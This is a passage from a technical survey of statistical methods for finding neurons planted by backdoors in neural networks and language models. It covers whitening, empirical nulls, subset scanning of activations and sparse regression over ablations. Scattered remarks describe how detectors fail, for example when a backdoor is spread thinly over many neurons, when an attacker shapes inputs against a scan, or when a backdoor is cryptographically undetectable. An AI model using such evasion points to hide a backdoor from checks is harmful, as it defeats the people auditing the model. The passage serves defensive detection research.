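Apart from scaling, multiplying the scores by Ω subtracts from each unit *i*'s score its best linear prediction from all the other scores. If the original noise had standard deviation 1, the prediction error has variance 1/Ωᵢᵢ, so a shift of *a* becomes *a*√Ωᵢᵢ standard deviations. In the common-factor example, Ωᵢᵢ is very close to 4, which again doubles the shift. The gain is smaller when correlations are weaker. If the neurons form a chain in which each has a correlation of 0.4 with its two neighbours and none with the rest, the detection boundary for seven neurons in 12,000 falls from 2.4 to 1.8.

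Whitening, a more familiar transformation, multiplies the scores by the square root of Ω to make the noise independent. Jin and Ke showed that this is usually not the best choice when planted units are rare. Whitening moves some of a planted unit's signal onto the units correlated with it, and higher criticism gains more from a strong signal than from independent noise. For pairs with a correlation of 0.75, exact localisation requires a shift of 6.3 on the raw scores, 4.6 after whitening and 4.2 after multiplying by Ω.

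Both transformations can flag normal neurons, because a planted neuron distorts the predictions for every neuron correlated with it. A positive correlation lowers those neurons' scores, which is harmless when only high scores are suspicious, but a negative correlation raises them. For localisation, Jin and Ke therefore use a separate method, graphlet screening, which tests small groups of correlated neurons together.

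### When the covariance has to be estimated

A searcher rarely knows Σ, which has 72 million distinct entries for 12,000 neurons. Hall and Jin considered noise that behaves like a regular time series, whose covariance is much easier to estimate than an arbitrary one. Even so, they require the number of observations to grow faster than *n* times *k*, which is 84,000 in the running example. Without assumptions about its structure, a covariance matrix estimated from fewer inputs than neurons has no inverse.

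*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem in a defence against backdoors. It uses whitening in the same way, but to find poisoned training images instead of planted neurons. An earlier defence, from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), relied on the trace that poisoned images leave in the covariance of a network's internal activations. It scored each image along the direction in which the activations varied most and discarded the highest-scoring images.

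This earlier defence failed against a single-pixel attack when the training set contained between 64 and 256 poisoned images alongside 5,000 clean images in the target class. It removed clean images instead, and the retrained network was more vulnerable than one trained with no defence. The poisoned images differed from the clean ones in directions where activations varied little, so the method missed the difference. Whitening with the covariance of the clean images gives every direction equal variance, which makes the difference easier to detect.

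Hayase and colleagues did not know which images were clean, so they used a robust estimator, which limits how much a small share of bad data can distort the estimate. For activations with *d* coordinates and a poisoned share ε, it needs on the order of *d*²/ε² images. They had 4,096 coordinates and only about 5,000 images per class, so they first reduced the activations to a small number of leading directions. Keeping too few can discard the direction that separates the poison, while keeping too many brings in heavy-tailed directions that distort the estimate. In one case, 60 directions were too many. When it chose this number automatically, SPECTRE removed the single-pixel backdoor at every poisoning level they tried.

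The scoring method used after whitening also affected how many poisoned images the defence removed. In one test, 250 poisoned images carried one of two triggers, and the defence discarded the 375 most suspicious images. Scoring images along the single direction of greatest variance left 97 poisoned images, scoring them by overall distance from the centre left 69, and using a score that weighted several leading directions left 30.

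*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows with a constructed example that an ordinary covariance estimate can make whitening useless. Poisoned data add variance in their own direction, so whitening shrinks that direction. If 5% of the examples lie 10 standard deviations from the rest, they raise the standard deviation in that direction from 1 to 2.4, and whitening reduces their distance from the rest to 4.2. Whitening also gives all directions the same variance, so a search for the direction of greatest variance picks one at random.

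The same thing can happen in a search for neurons, because the seven planted neurons fire together whenever the trigger appears. Suppose half the inputs used to estimate the covariance contain the trigger, and the trigger raises each planted neuron's activation by 4 standard deviations. Six of the neurons then predict 96% of the seventh's shift, and subtracting that prediction reduces the shift from 4 to 0.16. The planted neurons then look more ordinary than in the raw scores. Estimating the covariance from clean inputs avoids this, although a neuron that never fires on clean inputs has no variance to estimate.

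### Fitting the null distribution to the scores

A searcher who can't estimate the covariance can still correct the null distribution. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, recommends checking whether the assumed null fits the scores and using an empirical null if it doesn't. The searcher fits a normal curve to the central peak of the histogram of scores, then measures each score against the fitted mean and standard deviation instead of 0 and 1. Efron's "zero assumption" is that most scores near the centre come from ordinary units.

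In the common-factor example with *W* = +3, the fitted mean is 2.6 and the fitted standard deviation is 0.5. A cutoff 3.86 fitted standard deviations above the fitted mean is a raw score of 4.5, and the expected number of false alarms falls from 70 back to 0.7. Fitting the mean and standard deviation gives the searcher the benefit of subtracting the factor, even if they don't know it exists.

When some correlations are positive and others negative, the histogram becomes wider or narrower instead of moving sideways. Efron approximates its variance as 1 + √2*A*, where *A* is random with mean 0 and the same standard deviation as the correlations between pairs of scores. In a breast cancer dataset of 3,226 genes, the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.15. If *A* equals 0.15, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.10, and 12,000 ordinary neurons would produce about 2.7 false alarms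 above 3.86 instead of 0.7.

The choice of null can decide the result. On the breast cancer data, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at the 10% level listed 107 genes with the standard normal null and none with the empirical null. On HIV data with 7,680 genes, where the histogram was narrower than the standard normal, switching to the empirical null increased the list from 22 genes to 180. Correlation between genes may not be the only cause of a wide histogram, since unrecorded differences between patients also widen it.

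Efron also simulated 3,000 correlated scores, 300 of them from real effects, and applied the same procedure with the standard normal null. False discoveries made up 9.1% of the list on average, close to the 10% target. But they made up only 3% in the 5% of runs with the narrowest histograms, and 29% in the 5% with the widest. A searcher has only one run, but the width of its histogram gives some warning of whether the share of false discoveries is likely to be high or low. Randomly shuffling the labels, such as which inputs count as triggered, doesn't give this warning, because a null distribution built from shuffled data doesn't reveal the effects of correlation (*Size, power and false discovery rates*, 2007).

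A large number of planted units can distort the fit. Seven neurons in 12,000 have no noticeable effect, but if a backdoor shifts 10% of the units upwards, the median can move by up to 0.14 standard deviations, and with 30% it can move by up to 0.57. Units with small shifts distort a fit of the central peak most because they land inside it. They widen the fitted null, which raises the cutoff and hides other planted units. An attacker who spreads a backdoor thinly over many neurons would therefore lower each neuron's score and also weaken this method.

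Kotekal and Gao proved that, with enough units, the width of the null distribution can be estimated accurately whenever fewer than half the units are planted, whatever their shifts. Estimating the centre requires the number of planted units to fall short of half by much more than √*n*, which is 110 for 12,000 neurons. However, their estimators depend on the noise being exactly normal. Using an empirical null also adds error, even when there is little contamination. Efron found that it doubled or tripled the standard error of the estimated false-discovery rate near the usual cutoff.

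### Heavy tails

Fitting the centre and width of the histogram doesn't correct the shape of its tails, and the threshold for 12,000 neurons depends on values that only about one in 12,000 reaches. For example, the tail of the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−|*x*|), falls off much more slowly than the normal tail.

For Laplace noise, Gao and Stoev's boundary for exact localisation is

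*a* > ln *n* + ln *k*

With *n* = 12,000 and *k* = 7 this gives 9.39 + 1.95 = 11.34. The standard deviation of this distribution is √2, so the requirement is about 8.0 standard deviations, compared with 6.3 for normal noise. The difference is larger in a direct calculation for 12,000 neurons:

| | Normal noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary for exact localisation, in standard deviations | 6.3 | 8.0 |
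| Shift needed for a 95% chance of an exact list | 7.3 | 12.2 |
| Ordinary neurons above 3.86 (average) | 0.7 | 26 |
| Ordinary neurons above 4.46, the normal Bonferroni cutoff (average) | 0.05 | 11 |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who computes *p*-values from a normal distribution. Bonferroni's guarantee holds under any correlation, but it assumes the *p*-values are correct.

For some distributions, thresholding rules have no sharp boundary. The tail probability of Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom falls only as the inverse cube of the distance. The largest of 12,000 such values has a median of about 15 standard deviations and exceeds 37 in one search out of 20, so no threshold is both safe and useful.

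With tails heavier than Laplace, the highest scores may not be the most suspicious. Gao and Stoev give an example with two units, one of them planted with a shift of 1, and noise whose log-density falls with the square root of distance from zero. The scores are 1 and 2. If the unit scoring 2 is planted, both noise values are 1. If the unit scoring 1 is planted, its noise is 0 and the other unit's is 2. One large noise value is more likely than two moderate ones under this distribution, so the planted unit is probably the one with the lower score. A searcher who knows roughly how large a planted shift can be therefore has reason to suspect that a score far above that range is a natural outlier.

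Averaging over many inputs brings each neuron's noise closer to a normal distribution, as long as the noise has finite variance. Averaging doesn't help with an ordinary neuron whose activation is extreme on nearly every input.

### Natural outliers in language models

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 100,000 times as large as typical ones. These values appear at particular tokens, such as the first in the text, and stay nearly constant whatever the input. The network uses them as fixed bias terms, and they draw attention towards the tokens where they occur. A scan that ranks units by raw activation would therefore put these coordinates at the top even in a clean model.

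Scanning the weights has a similar problem. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to generate text. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rises about a thousandfold, and its accuracy on standard tasks falls to the level of guessing. These "super weights" also produce unusually large activations, so one natural outlier can cause false alarms in scans of both weights and activations.

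Checking whether the model needs a unit doesn't reliably identify natural outliers either. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) examined a wider range of models and found that suppressing massive activations does not always cause a collapse. An extreme unit may therefore be natural rather than planted, even if the model works without it.

A better score divides the change in each unit's activation between triggered and clean inputs by that unit's variation on clean inputs. A very large but constant activation then contributes almost nothing. For weights, subtracting those of a reference model cancels natural outliers in the same way. Without a reference model, the searcher has to ablate the suspect weights, and removing a super weight may stop a backdoor only because it disables the whole model.

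## Scanning activations for the most anomalous group of units

Subset scanning compares each activation with the same unit's activations on clean inputs, then searches for the group of units whose activations are, taken together, the most surprisingly high. This avoids two problems. A threshold based on the normal curve is unreliable when activations have heavy tails, and a shift can't be measured in standard deviations if a neuron is silent on every clean input, because its standard deviation is zero. *Deep Mining* (Speakman et al., 2020) applied the method to neural networks to find which inputs produce larger activations than expected, and at which units. Celia Cintas, Victor Akinwande and others, most of them at IBM Research Africa, have since tried it on images, speech and text.

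### Turning activations into p-values

The searcher first runs the network on *B* clean inputs, called the background, and records every unit's activation. A new input then gives each unit an empirical *p*-value:

*p* = (1 + number of background inputs on which the unit was at least as active) / (*B* + 1)

If the new input is also clean, its activation is equally likely to take any rank among the background activations, so the *p*-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the shape of the unit's distribution. A coordinate that is always very large therefore gets ordinary *p*-values. A planted ReLU neuron that outputs zero on the whole background gets the smallest possible *p*-value when it fires.

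With *B* clean inputs as the background, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so a *p*-value of 1/12,000 requires at least 11,999 clean inputs. A Bonferroni correction for 12,000 neurons at the 5% level would require 239,999. With only 300 clean inputs, each ordinary neuron has a 1 in 301 chance of exceeding all its background activations, and about 40 of the 12,000 do so on any new clean input. Seven planted neurons would tie with those 40 whether the trigger shifted them by 6 standard deviations or by 600. More triggered inputs separate the two groups, because the planted neurons reach the minimum *p*-value every time, while hardly any ordinary neuron reaches it on even five of ten inputs.

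Ties can also make *p*-values too high on average. A ReLU neuron that is usually at zero, for example, gets a *p*-value of 1 whenever it is at zero again. Akumu, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, instead give each activation a range of *p*-values, from which the searcher can draw one at random. They also replace the stored activations with a histogram for each unit, which cut memory use from 834 to 570 megabytes for a layer of more than 30,000 units. This loses some resolution because all activations in the same bin get the same range.

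### Scoring a group

Take any group of *N* *p*-values and a level α, and let *x* be the share of them that are at or below α. By chance this share would be about α. The Berk–Jones score measures the surplus:

*F* = *N* [*x* ln(*x*/α) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − α))]

The score *F* is zero when *x* equals α and grows with both the surplus and the size of the group. The scan searches for the group and the level α that maximize *F*. The result is a non-parametric scan statistic, meaning that it assumes no particular distribution for the activations.

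A layer of 12,000 units has 2^12,000 possible groups, too many to score individually. The search is feasible because of the linear-time subset scanning property, which the statistician Daniel Neill described in 2012. At a fixed level, a group's score depends only on its size and on how many of its *p*-values are small. The best group of 50 units therefore consists of the 50 with the largest shares of small *p*-values. The searcher sorts the units by that share and scores only the top one, the top two, and so on. One of these 12,000 groups is certain to have the highest score of all possible groups.

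For a single input this becomes very simple, since each unit has only one *p*-value. The best group at level α consists of every unit at or below α. If there are *k* of them, *x* is 1 and the score is

*F* = *k* ln(1/α)

### Calibrating the score

On a clean input, about 12 of 12,000 units have *p*-values below 0.001. The scan groups those 12 units, for a score of 12 × 6.91, or about 83. If the searcher had chosen the 12 units beforehand, this score would be overwhelming evidence, because the chance that all 12 fall below 0.001 is e^(−83), or 10^(−36). But the scan selects units because their *p*-values are small, and it can find a similar group on almost any clean input.

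An input with 30 small *p*-values scores about 207, which is high only if clean inputs rarely score that much. If the units were independent, about 4% of clean inputs would have at least 19 small *p*-values, for a score of 131 or more, and about one in 100,000 would have at least 30. Real activations are correlated, which makes the count vary more, so the searcher should run the same scan on clean inputs left out of the background and use their scores to set the cutoff.

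Researchers also use subset scanning outside neural networks, where they often calibrate it by simulation. In *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets*, Mulang', Ogallo and colleagues (2021) scanned insurance records for groups of knee patients with unusually many joint replacements, and used a parametric bootstrap to judge whether the highest-scoring group's score was significant. For a network, such a simulation would have to reproduce the correlations between units, which are already present in activations from real clean inputs.

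The level matters as much as the cutoff. The table assumes seven neurons shifted by 6.3 standard deviations, independent noise, a single triggered input and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

| Level α | Ordinary neurons at or below α (average) | Smallest background that allows this level | Chance of detecting the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 4,400 | 2 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 120 | 99 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 12 | 999 | 54% |
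| 1/12,000 | 1 | 11,999 | nearly 100% |

The first row is included because a scan with no limit on its level ends up close to that row's level. On a clean input, the *k*-th smallest of 12,000 *p*-values is about *k*/12,000, so the score of the *k* smallest is about *k* ln(12,000/*k*). This score peaks at *k* = 12,000/e, or 4,415, so the "most anomalous group" on a clean input contains more than a third of the layer. Seven planted neurons add about 4 to that count, which has a standard deviation of 53. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues, 2020) allowed every level up to 0.5. That setting suits disturbances spread over hundreds or thousands of units, but it would miss a handful of planted neurons even if each was shifted very strongly.

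Higher criticism can replace Berk–Jones. It divides the surplus by its standard deviation, so it favours small groups with extreme *p*-values. In *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021), Cintas, Speakman and colleagues compared the two on computer-generated digits and found Berk–Jones better at flagging single images, probably because the generated images disturbed many units at once.

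### Searching over inputs and units together

When a searcher has a batch of inputs, some of which may contain a trigger, the *p*-values form a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The aim is to find a set of rows and a set of columns that together hold the largest surplus of small *p*-values. The linear-time property does not cover both choices at once, so Cintas and colleagues alternate between them:

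1. Start with a random set of inputs and a random set of units.
2. Keep the units fixed. For each level α on a grid, sort the inputs by their share of small *p*-values at those units, score the top one, top two and so on, and keep the best set.
3. Keep the new inputs fixed and choose the best units in the same way.
4. Repeat until the score stops rising.

Each step finds the best inputs for the current units or the best units for the current inputs, but the search can stop at a local maximum, where changing only the inputs or only the units cannot raise the score. Suppose a network has two backdoors. One trigger appears on 200 inputs and activates seven units, and the other appears on 100 inputs and activates seven different units. At level 0.001, the second backdoor's inputs and units score 4,835. If the search selects exactly these, adding inputs with the first trigger lowers the score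 because the seven selected units are inactive on them. Adding the first backdoor's units also lowers it because they are inactive on the 100 selected inputs. Yet all 300 inputs and all 14 units together would score about 11,600.

The usual remedy is to restart from many random sets and keep the highest score, though no number of restarts proves that the result is the true maximum. In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) scanned in three rounds, removing the inputs already found before each new round, and took the union of the results. This approach would help with two triggers.

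The method is fast enough for large layers. In a layer with 131,200 weights, Cintas and colleagues scanned a single image in 62 seconds on a desktop computer and 1,000 images together in about four minutes.

### Attacked images, attacked speech and generated faces

Most of the experiments concern adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input so that a network produces a wrong output. The network itself is unmodified. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff, so a detector with a high AUC still needs its cutoff calibrated.

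In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error* (2020), Cintas, Speakman and colleagues scanned an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input image. The background was 7,000 clean images, and the test compared 1,500 other clean images with 1,500 attacked ones. In the first convolutional layer, the AUC for four kinds of attack was between 0.86 and 0.97 on pictures of clothing and at least 0.999 on handwritten digits. The scan still worked fairly well when the autoencoder's training data included attacked images. For one attack on the clothing pictures, the AUC in that layer fell from 0.964 to 0.909 with 1% contamination and to 0.823 with 9%.

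Akinwande and colleagues tested two speech recognisers, DeepSpeech and Lingvo, on recordings with added noise that made the system transcribe a sentence the attacker chose. For DeepSpeech, they used 800 background recordings and tested on 200 clean and 90 attacked ones. For Lingvo, they used 300 background, 100 clean and 100 attacked recordings.

In their work on generated images, Cintas and colleagues scanned the discriminators of several image generators. A discriminator is the half of such a system that learns to tell real images from generated ones. They used 5,000 real images as the background. One test used photographs of faces in which a generator had changed the hair colour, sex or age.

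| Inputs scanned one at a time | AUC in the best layer | AUC in the worst layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked clothing images (one attack) | 0.972 | 0.342 |
| Attacked digits (same attack) | 1.0 | 0.228 |
| Attacked speech, DeepSpeech, first dataset | 0.973 | 0.158 |
| Attacked speech, DeepSpeech, second dataset | 0.982 | 0.038 |
| Attacked speech, Lingvo | 0.755 | 0.479 |
| Edited faces | 0.997 | 0.225 |

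In the right-hand column, an AUC of 0.038 means that attacked recordings nearly always scored lower than clean ones. These scans look only for unusually high activations, and in layers with such low AUCs the attack presumably pushed activations down or towards the middle. The best layer was one of the first two in the autoencoder, the third of four in DeepSpeech and near the end of the discriminator for edited faces. The researchers could identify the best layer because they knew which inputs were anomalous. A defender with only clean inputs would have to scan every layer and raise the cutoff to account for the extra chances of a false alarm.

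Scanning inputs in groups helps when many of them share the anomaly. In the first layer of the face discriminator, the AUC for single edited faces was 0.225, but the scan perfectly distinguished batches in which half the faces were edited from batches of real ones. With 20% edited, the AUC fell to 0.478. Another test used wholly generated faces and measured how well the scan identified the fakes within each batch. When half the batch was fake, the best layer gave a precision of 94% and a recall of 90%. When 10% was fake, recall was 94% but precision dropped to 48%, so the scan flagged about a fifth of the batch and about half of those images were real. Cintas and colleagues recommend scanning images one at a time when batches contain so few fakes. When a defender looks for a rare trigger in ordinary traffic, far fewer than 10% of the inputs are likely to contain it.

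Akinwande and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the scan and shapes the noise to keep the *p*-values evenly spread. They argue that this attack would be very slow, since one of the existing attacks already took ten hours per recording, but they didn't try it. Their argument is weaker for backdoors, because an attacker who controls training can change the network as well as the input.

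### Language models

Rateike and colleagues ran the first of these scans on language models. They used true statements, such as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya", as the background and scanned sets of 800 statements, 10% of them false. Because activations could shift in either direction, they scanned for both unusually high and unusually low values and merged the results. In BERT, an older and smaller model, precision was about 10%, no better than picking statements at random. In OPT, a model with 6.7 billion weights, the merged scan reached 69% precision and 42% recall at layer 24. A classifier trained on labelled false statements had 27% precision and 75% recall at the same layer. The scan did well for a method that used no false statements for training, but its precision varied widely between test sets, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. The levels they tried ran from 0.05 to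 0.5, so this scan too was suited to widespread shifts.

The same group applied the scan to personas, meaning the traits, moral theories and political views that a text can express, in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025). For each of 14 personas, they collected 300 statements that fitted it and 300 that did not. They ran the statements through Llama 3 8B and scanned the 4,096 coordinates of the last layer at each statement's final token, using the non-fitting statements as background. The scan picked out the fitting statements with precision from 77% to nearly 100% and recall from 76% to nearly 100%. Telling a persona from others on the same topic was harder, with precision between 42% and 63% for nine of the 14.

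Cintas and colleagues then compared the groups of coordinates the scan returned. The five moral theories shared 719 coordinates, or 17.6% of the layer, and each had only 15 to 57 unique to it. The four political views shared 386, and each had between 84 and 227 unique to it. They conclude that the model stores political views more separately than moral theories. The counts may also reflect the scan's tendency to return large groups and the similarity of the statements, since statements about ethics differ from their background set in vocabulary and tone as well as in doctrine. *Many Are My Names* (2026) has since studied personas in a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, using SAE features instead of a scan.

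### Whether the returned units are the right ones

All the precision and recall figures above are for inputs. They give little information about the units, because a scan can flag exactly the right inputs and still return mostly wrong units.

Suppose the searcher has ten triggered inputs, and seven planted neurons among 12,000 have *p*-values below 0.001 on every one of them. Those seven alone score 484. But about 120 ordinary neurons will, by chance, have a *p*-value that small on one of the ten inputs. Adding all of them raises the score to about 780, because one in ten of their *p*-values is small, a hundred times the expected share, and the score doesn't correct for the searcher picking these neurons after seeing their *p*-values. The highest-scoring group therefore has 127 neurons, of which 6% are planted. With 100 triggered inputs, the seven score 4,835, and adding every neuron with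 at least one small *p*-value would lower this to about 3,600. The linear-time property guarantees that the search finds the highest-scoring group in both cases, but that group is the support only in the second.

With ten inputs, a searcher could rank the neurons by their share of small *p*-values, and the seven would stand out because they have small *p*-values on all ten inputs. The scan's internal ranking is more useful for localisation than the group the scan returns.

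The published studies offer some indirect evidence about units. In the generated-image experiments, scans with higher criticism returned much the same group whenever the batch contained fakes, and unrelated groups when all the images were real. The groups therefore responded to something in the fakes, although a consistent group can still include many units that merely correlate with the relevant ones. For the personas, Cintas and colleagues report that a classifier restricted to the returned coordinates was as accurate as one using all 4,096. This would be stronger evidence if a random group of the same size did worse, which is far from certain when the group has several hundred coordinates and the layer's activity is highly correlated. The researchers did not alter any activations, so the effect of these coordinates on the model's output is unknown.

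*Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning* (Cintas, Das and colleagues, 2022) came close to directly testing whether the scan finds planted units. It used an image generator that produces "creative" pictures by switching on some neurons that are normally almost inactive. These neurons are effectively planted units, and the program that switches them on has a list of them. With a background of 250 samples, the scan distinguished batches in which half the pictures were creative from normal batches with an AUC of at least 0.99 on three datasets. When 10% of the pictures were creative, the AUC was about 0.95 or more. On single pictures it was 0.53 to 0.63, little better than guessing. Creative pictures produced larger groups of anomalous units on two of the datasets, and the groups looked different when projected onto two dimensions. The researchers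 did not report how many of the switched-on neurons were in the groups, though later work on backdoored image classifiers makes that comparison for its own methods.

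## Locating units by switching off groups of them

A scan of activations shows which units respond to a trigger, but some of them may not contribute to the backdoor. To find the units the backdoor depends on, a searcher has to switch units off and see whether the behaviour changes. Testing a layer of 12,000 neurons one at a time takes 12,000 runs. If only seven of them matter, switching off random groups can take about 140 runs.

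In each run, the searcher ablates a random group, feeds the network a batch of triggered inputs and records how much the behaviour changes. The drop in the log-odds of the attacker's output is a good measure, because probabilities stop at zero and one and so add up badly. Let *A*ᵢⱼ be 1 if run *i* ablated neuron *j* and 0 if it didn't, and let *w*ⱼ be the change that comes from ablating neuron *j*. If the effects add up, the results of *m* runs are

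*y* = *Aw* + noise

With fewer runs than neurons, infinitely many lists *w* fit the results. But only *k* entries of the true *w* are nonzero, so the searcher looks for a list with few nonzero entries that still fits *y*. Statisticians call this sparse regression, or compressed sensing when the searcher also designs the measurements. The method needs inputs containing the trigger or an approximation of it, because otherwise the backdoor behaviour doesn't occur and the searcher can't test which neurons it depends on.

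### Solving for the few

The searcher subtracts the average from *y* and from each column of *A*, then rescales the columns to a common size. If every run ablates a random half of the layer, the entries of *A* become +1 and −1.

The lasso picks the *w* that minimises

‖*y* − *Aw*‖² / (2*m*) + λ(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

The first term penalises a poor fit. The second is the same kind of penalty that keeps a sparse autoencoder's features few. A common way to find the minimum goes through the neurons in turn:

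1. Set every *w*ⱼ to zero, so that all of *y* is unexplained.
2. Take one neuron and compute how strongly its column correlates with the part of *y* that the other neurons leave unexplained.
3. Move this number towards zero by λ. If it was smaller than λ to begin with, set it to zero.
4. Subtract the neuron's new contribution from *y*, go on to the next neuron, and keep cycling until nothing changes.

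λ must be high enough to reject chance correlations. If each run has noise with standard deviation σ, the largest of *n* such correlations is about σ√(2 ln *n* / *m*), so λ should be a little above that. The final estimates are all too small by roughly λ, which the searcher can correct by refitting the selected neurons without the penalty.

Iterative hard thresholding replaces the penalty with a fixed number of survivors, *s*:

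*w* ← *H*ₛ(*w* + η*A*ᵀ(*y* − *Aw*))

1. Start with *w* at zero.
2. Use the current *w* to predict the results, and subtract the prediction from *y*.
3. Correlate each neuron's column with what remains, and add the result, times a step size η, to that neuron's entry.
4. Keep the *s* largest entries and set the others to zero (this is *H*ₛ). Return to step 2.

Suppose there are 140 noiseless runs and seven planted neurons with effects of 1. In the first round, every neuron's score includes crosstalk (chance correlation with the planted neurons' columns) with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The highest score among ordinary neurons is about 0.86, and some planted neurons score below that. The top seven include five to six planted neurons on average. Once the searcher subtracts their contributions, the crosstalk's standard deviation falls to about 0.14 and the highest ordinary score to about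 0.54, so the second round usually ranks all seven planted neurons highest.

### How many runs the lasso needs

The statistician Martin Wainwright proved in 2009 that the lasso starts to find the exact support at about

*m* = 2*k* ln(*n* − *k*) + *k* + 1

random measurements. For *n* = 12,000 and *k* = 7 this is 131.5 + 8, or about 140.

The formula comes from the same calculation as the thresholds for direct scoring. The lasso wrongly selects an ordinary neuron if that neuron's column correlates too strongly with the combined pattern of the planted ones. On a scale where the limit is 1, this correlation is close to normal with variance *k*/(*m* − *k* − 1). The largest of *n* − *k* such values is about √(2 ln(*n* − *k*)) standard deviations, and requiring it to stay below 1 gives the formula. If the seven neurons were already known, seven noiseless runs would be enough to solve for their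 effects, so nearly all of the 140 runs are needed to identify them.

Wainwright's result assumes that the entries of *A* are independent draws from a normal distribution and that each planted effect is large enough that the penalty λ doesn't shrink its estimate to zero. Like the boundaries for direct scoring, the result holds in the limit, so a cautious searcher would use more than 140 runs.

### Ablations as measurements

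Few networks work with half a layer switched off, because a random half will often include neurons that the model needs for any output at all. Random halves would otherwise be close to ideal measurements, since random signs behave much like normal draws. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, when they tested whether a few neurons could replace whole layers in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. In their tests, they kept on 17 "always on" neurons, each among the most important in its layer on more than a fifth of prompts.

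Switching off smaller groups does less damage but also gives less information. The next table shows how many runs are needed to bring each planted neuron's estimated effect to 6.3 standard deviations, the boundary for exact localisation. The numbers are for the case where the effect of one planted neuron equals the noise in a single run and the solver removes all the crosstalk.

| Neurons ablated in each run | Runs needed |
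|---|---|
| 1 | 480,000 |
| 12 | 40,000 |
| 120 | 4,000 |
| 1,200 | 440 |
| 6,000 | 160 |

When measurements are noisy, the advantage of groups is much larger than 140 against 12,000 suggests, because single ablations then need about 40 repetitions per neuron. Even groups of 120 neurons, 1% of the layer, reduce the work by a factor of more than a hundred.

Ordinary neurons also have small effects, so the true *w* is only approximately sparse. If each one changes the behaviour by 2% as much as a planted neuron does, in a random direction, ablating half the layer adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.1 times a planted neuron's effect. Using more triggered inputs per run doesn't reduce this noise, because it comes from which neurons are in the ablated group.

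A searcher who can compute gradients can estimate the effect of ablating each neuron in a network with just one forward and one backward pass. The estimate is the neuron's activation multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. Shilov and colleagues checked this method against neurons that earlier research had tied to addition. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in the layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons for plain sums and 14 of the 15 for sums about weekdays. The estimates still need testing because ablation is a large change and the derivative describes only the effect of small ones.

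### All or nothing

The lasso's 140 runs are more than the data strictly require. Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, found the minimum for any method when all planted effects are equal. With each effect set to 1 and the noise in a run to σ, it is

*m*\* = 2*k* ln(*n*/*k*) / ln(1 + *k*/σ²)

The formula divides the information needed by the most that one run can supply. Identifying *k* units out of *n* takes about *k* ln(*n*/*k*) nats of information, and a run supplies at most ½ ln(1 + *k*/σ²) nats.

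With slightly more than *m*\* runs, the set of *k* neurons that best fits the results is almost entirely correct. With slightly fewer, no method can find even a small fixed share of the planted neurons, or detect better than chance whether there are any. This is because a run gives the most information only while the searcher knows nothing about which neurons were planted. Once part of the set is known, the next result is partly predictable and so less informative. Getting all the information in *m*\* runs requires the maximum from every run, so the searcher can't have learned anything useful until the end.

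Direct scoring behaves differently. There, detection becomes possible at a weaker signal than localisation, and the list of suspects improves gradually.

The proof requires normally distributed measurements, a high ratio of *k* to σ², and *k* well below √*n* (110 here). With seven planted neurons, the jump is less abrupt than in the limit. *m*\* is about 50 if the noise equals one planted effect, and about 16 if the noise is a tenth of that. Reeves and colleagues point out that a single measurement is enough when there is no noise, because a sum of seven random numbers, known to infinite precision, matches only one set of seven.

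### What the data permit and what fast algorithms find

With between 50 and 140 runs, the results contain enough information to identify the seven neurons, but the lasso fails to find them. The method that does find them compares every possible set of seven, and 12,000 neurons have 7 × 10²⁴ such sets. At a billion sets per second, this would take more than 200 million years.

Theorists have closely studied a similar gap in sparse principal component analysis, which applies when the searcher has activations from many inputs but doesn't know which contain a trigger. The planted neurons rise and fall together, so the activations vary more than usual along one direction, which involves only *k* neurons. In the standard model, the variance is 1 + θ along this direction and 1 along every direction perpendicular to it.

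An exhaustive search looks for the *k* neurons whose joint activity varies most. Apart from constant factors, it needs *k* ln(*n*/*k*)/θ² inputs. A simple, fast method ranks the neurons by their individual variances. The extra variance θ is split among *k* neurons, so each one's variance rises only to 1 + θ/*k*. Detecting that rise takes about *k*² ln(*n*)/θ² inputs. With θ = 1 and seven planted neurons, the exhaustive search needs about 50 inputs and the ranking method about 460. With 30 planted neurons, they need about 180 and 8,500.

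More sophisticated fast algorithms improve on this only modestly when planted neurons are rare. In 2013 Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet showed that a fast algorithm that detected much weaker sparse directions would also solve the planted clique problem, which is to find a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Researchers have long believed this problem to be hard, which is a reason to think that no fast algorithm can do much better. Cryptographers have also designed backdoors that no fast algorithm can detect, provided that certain standard cryptographic problems are hard.

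### Choosing each group after seeing earlier results

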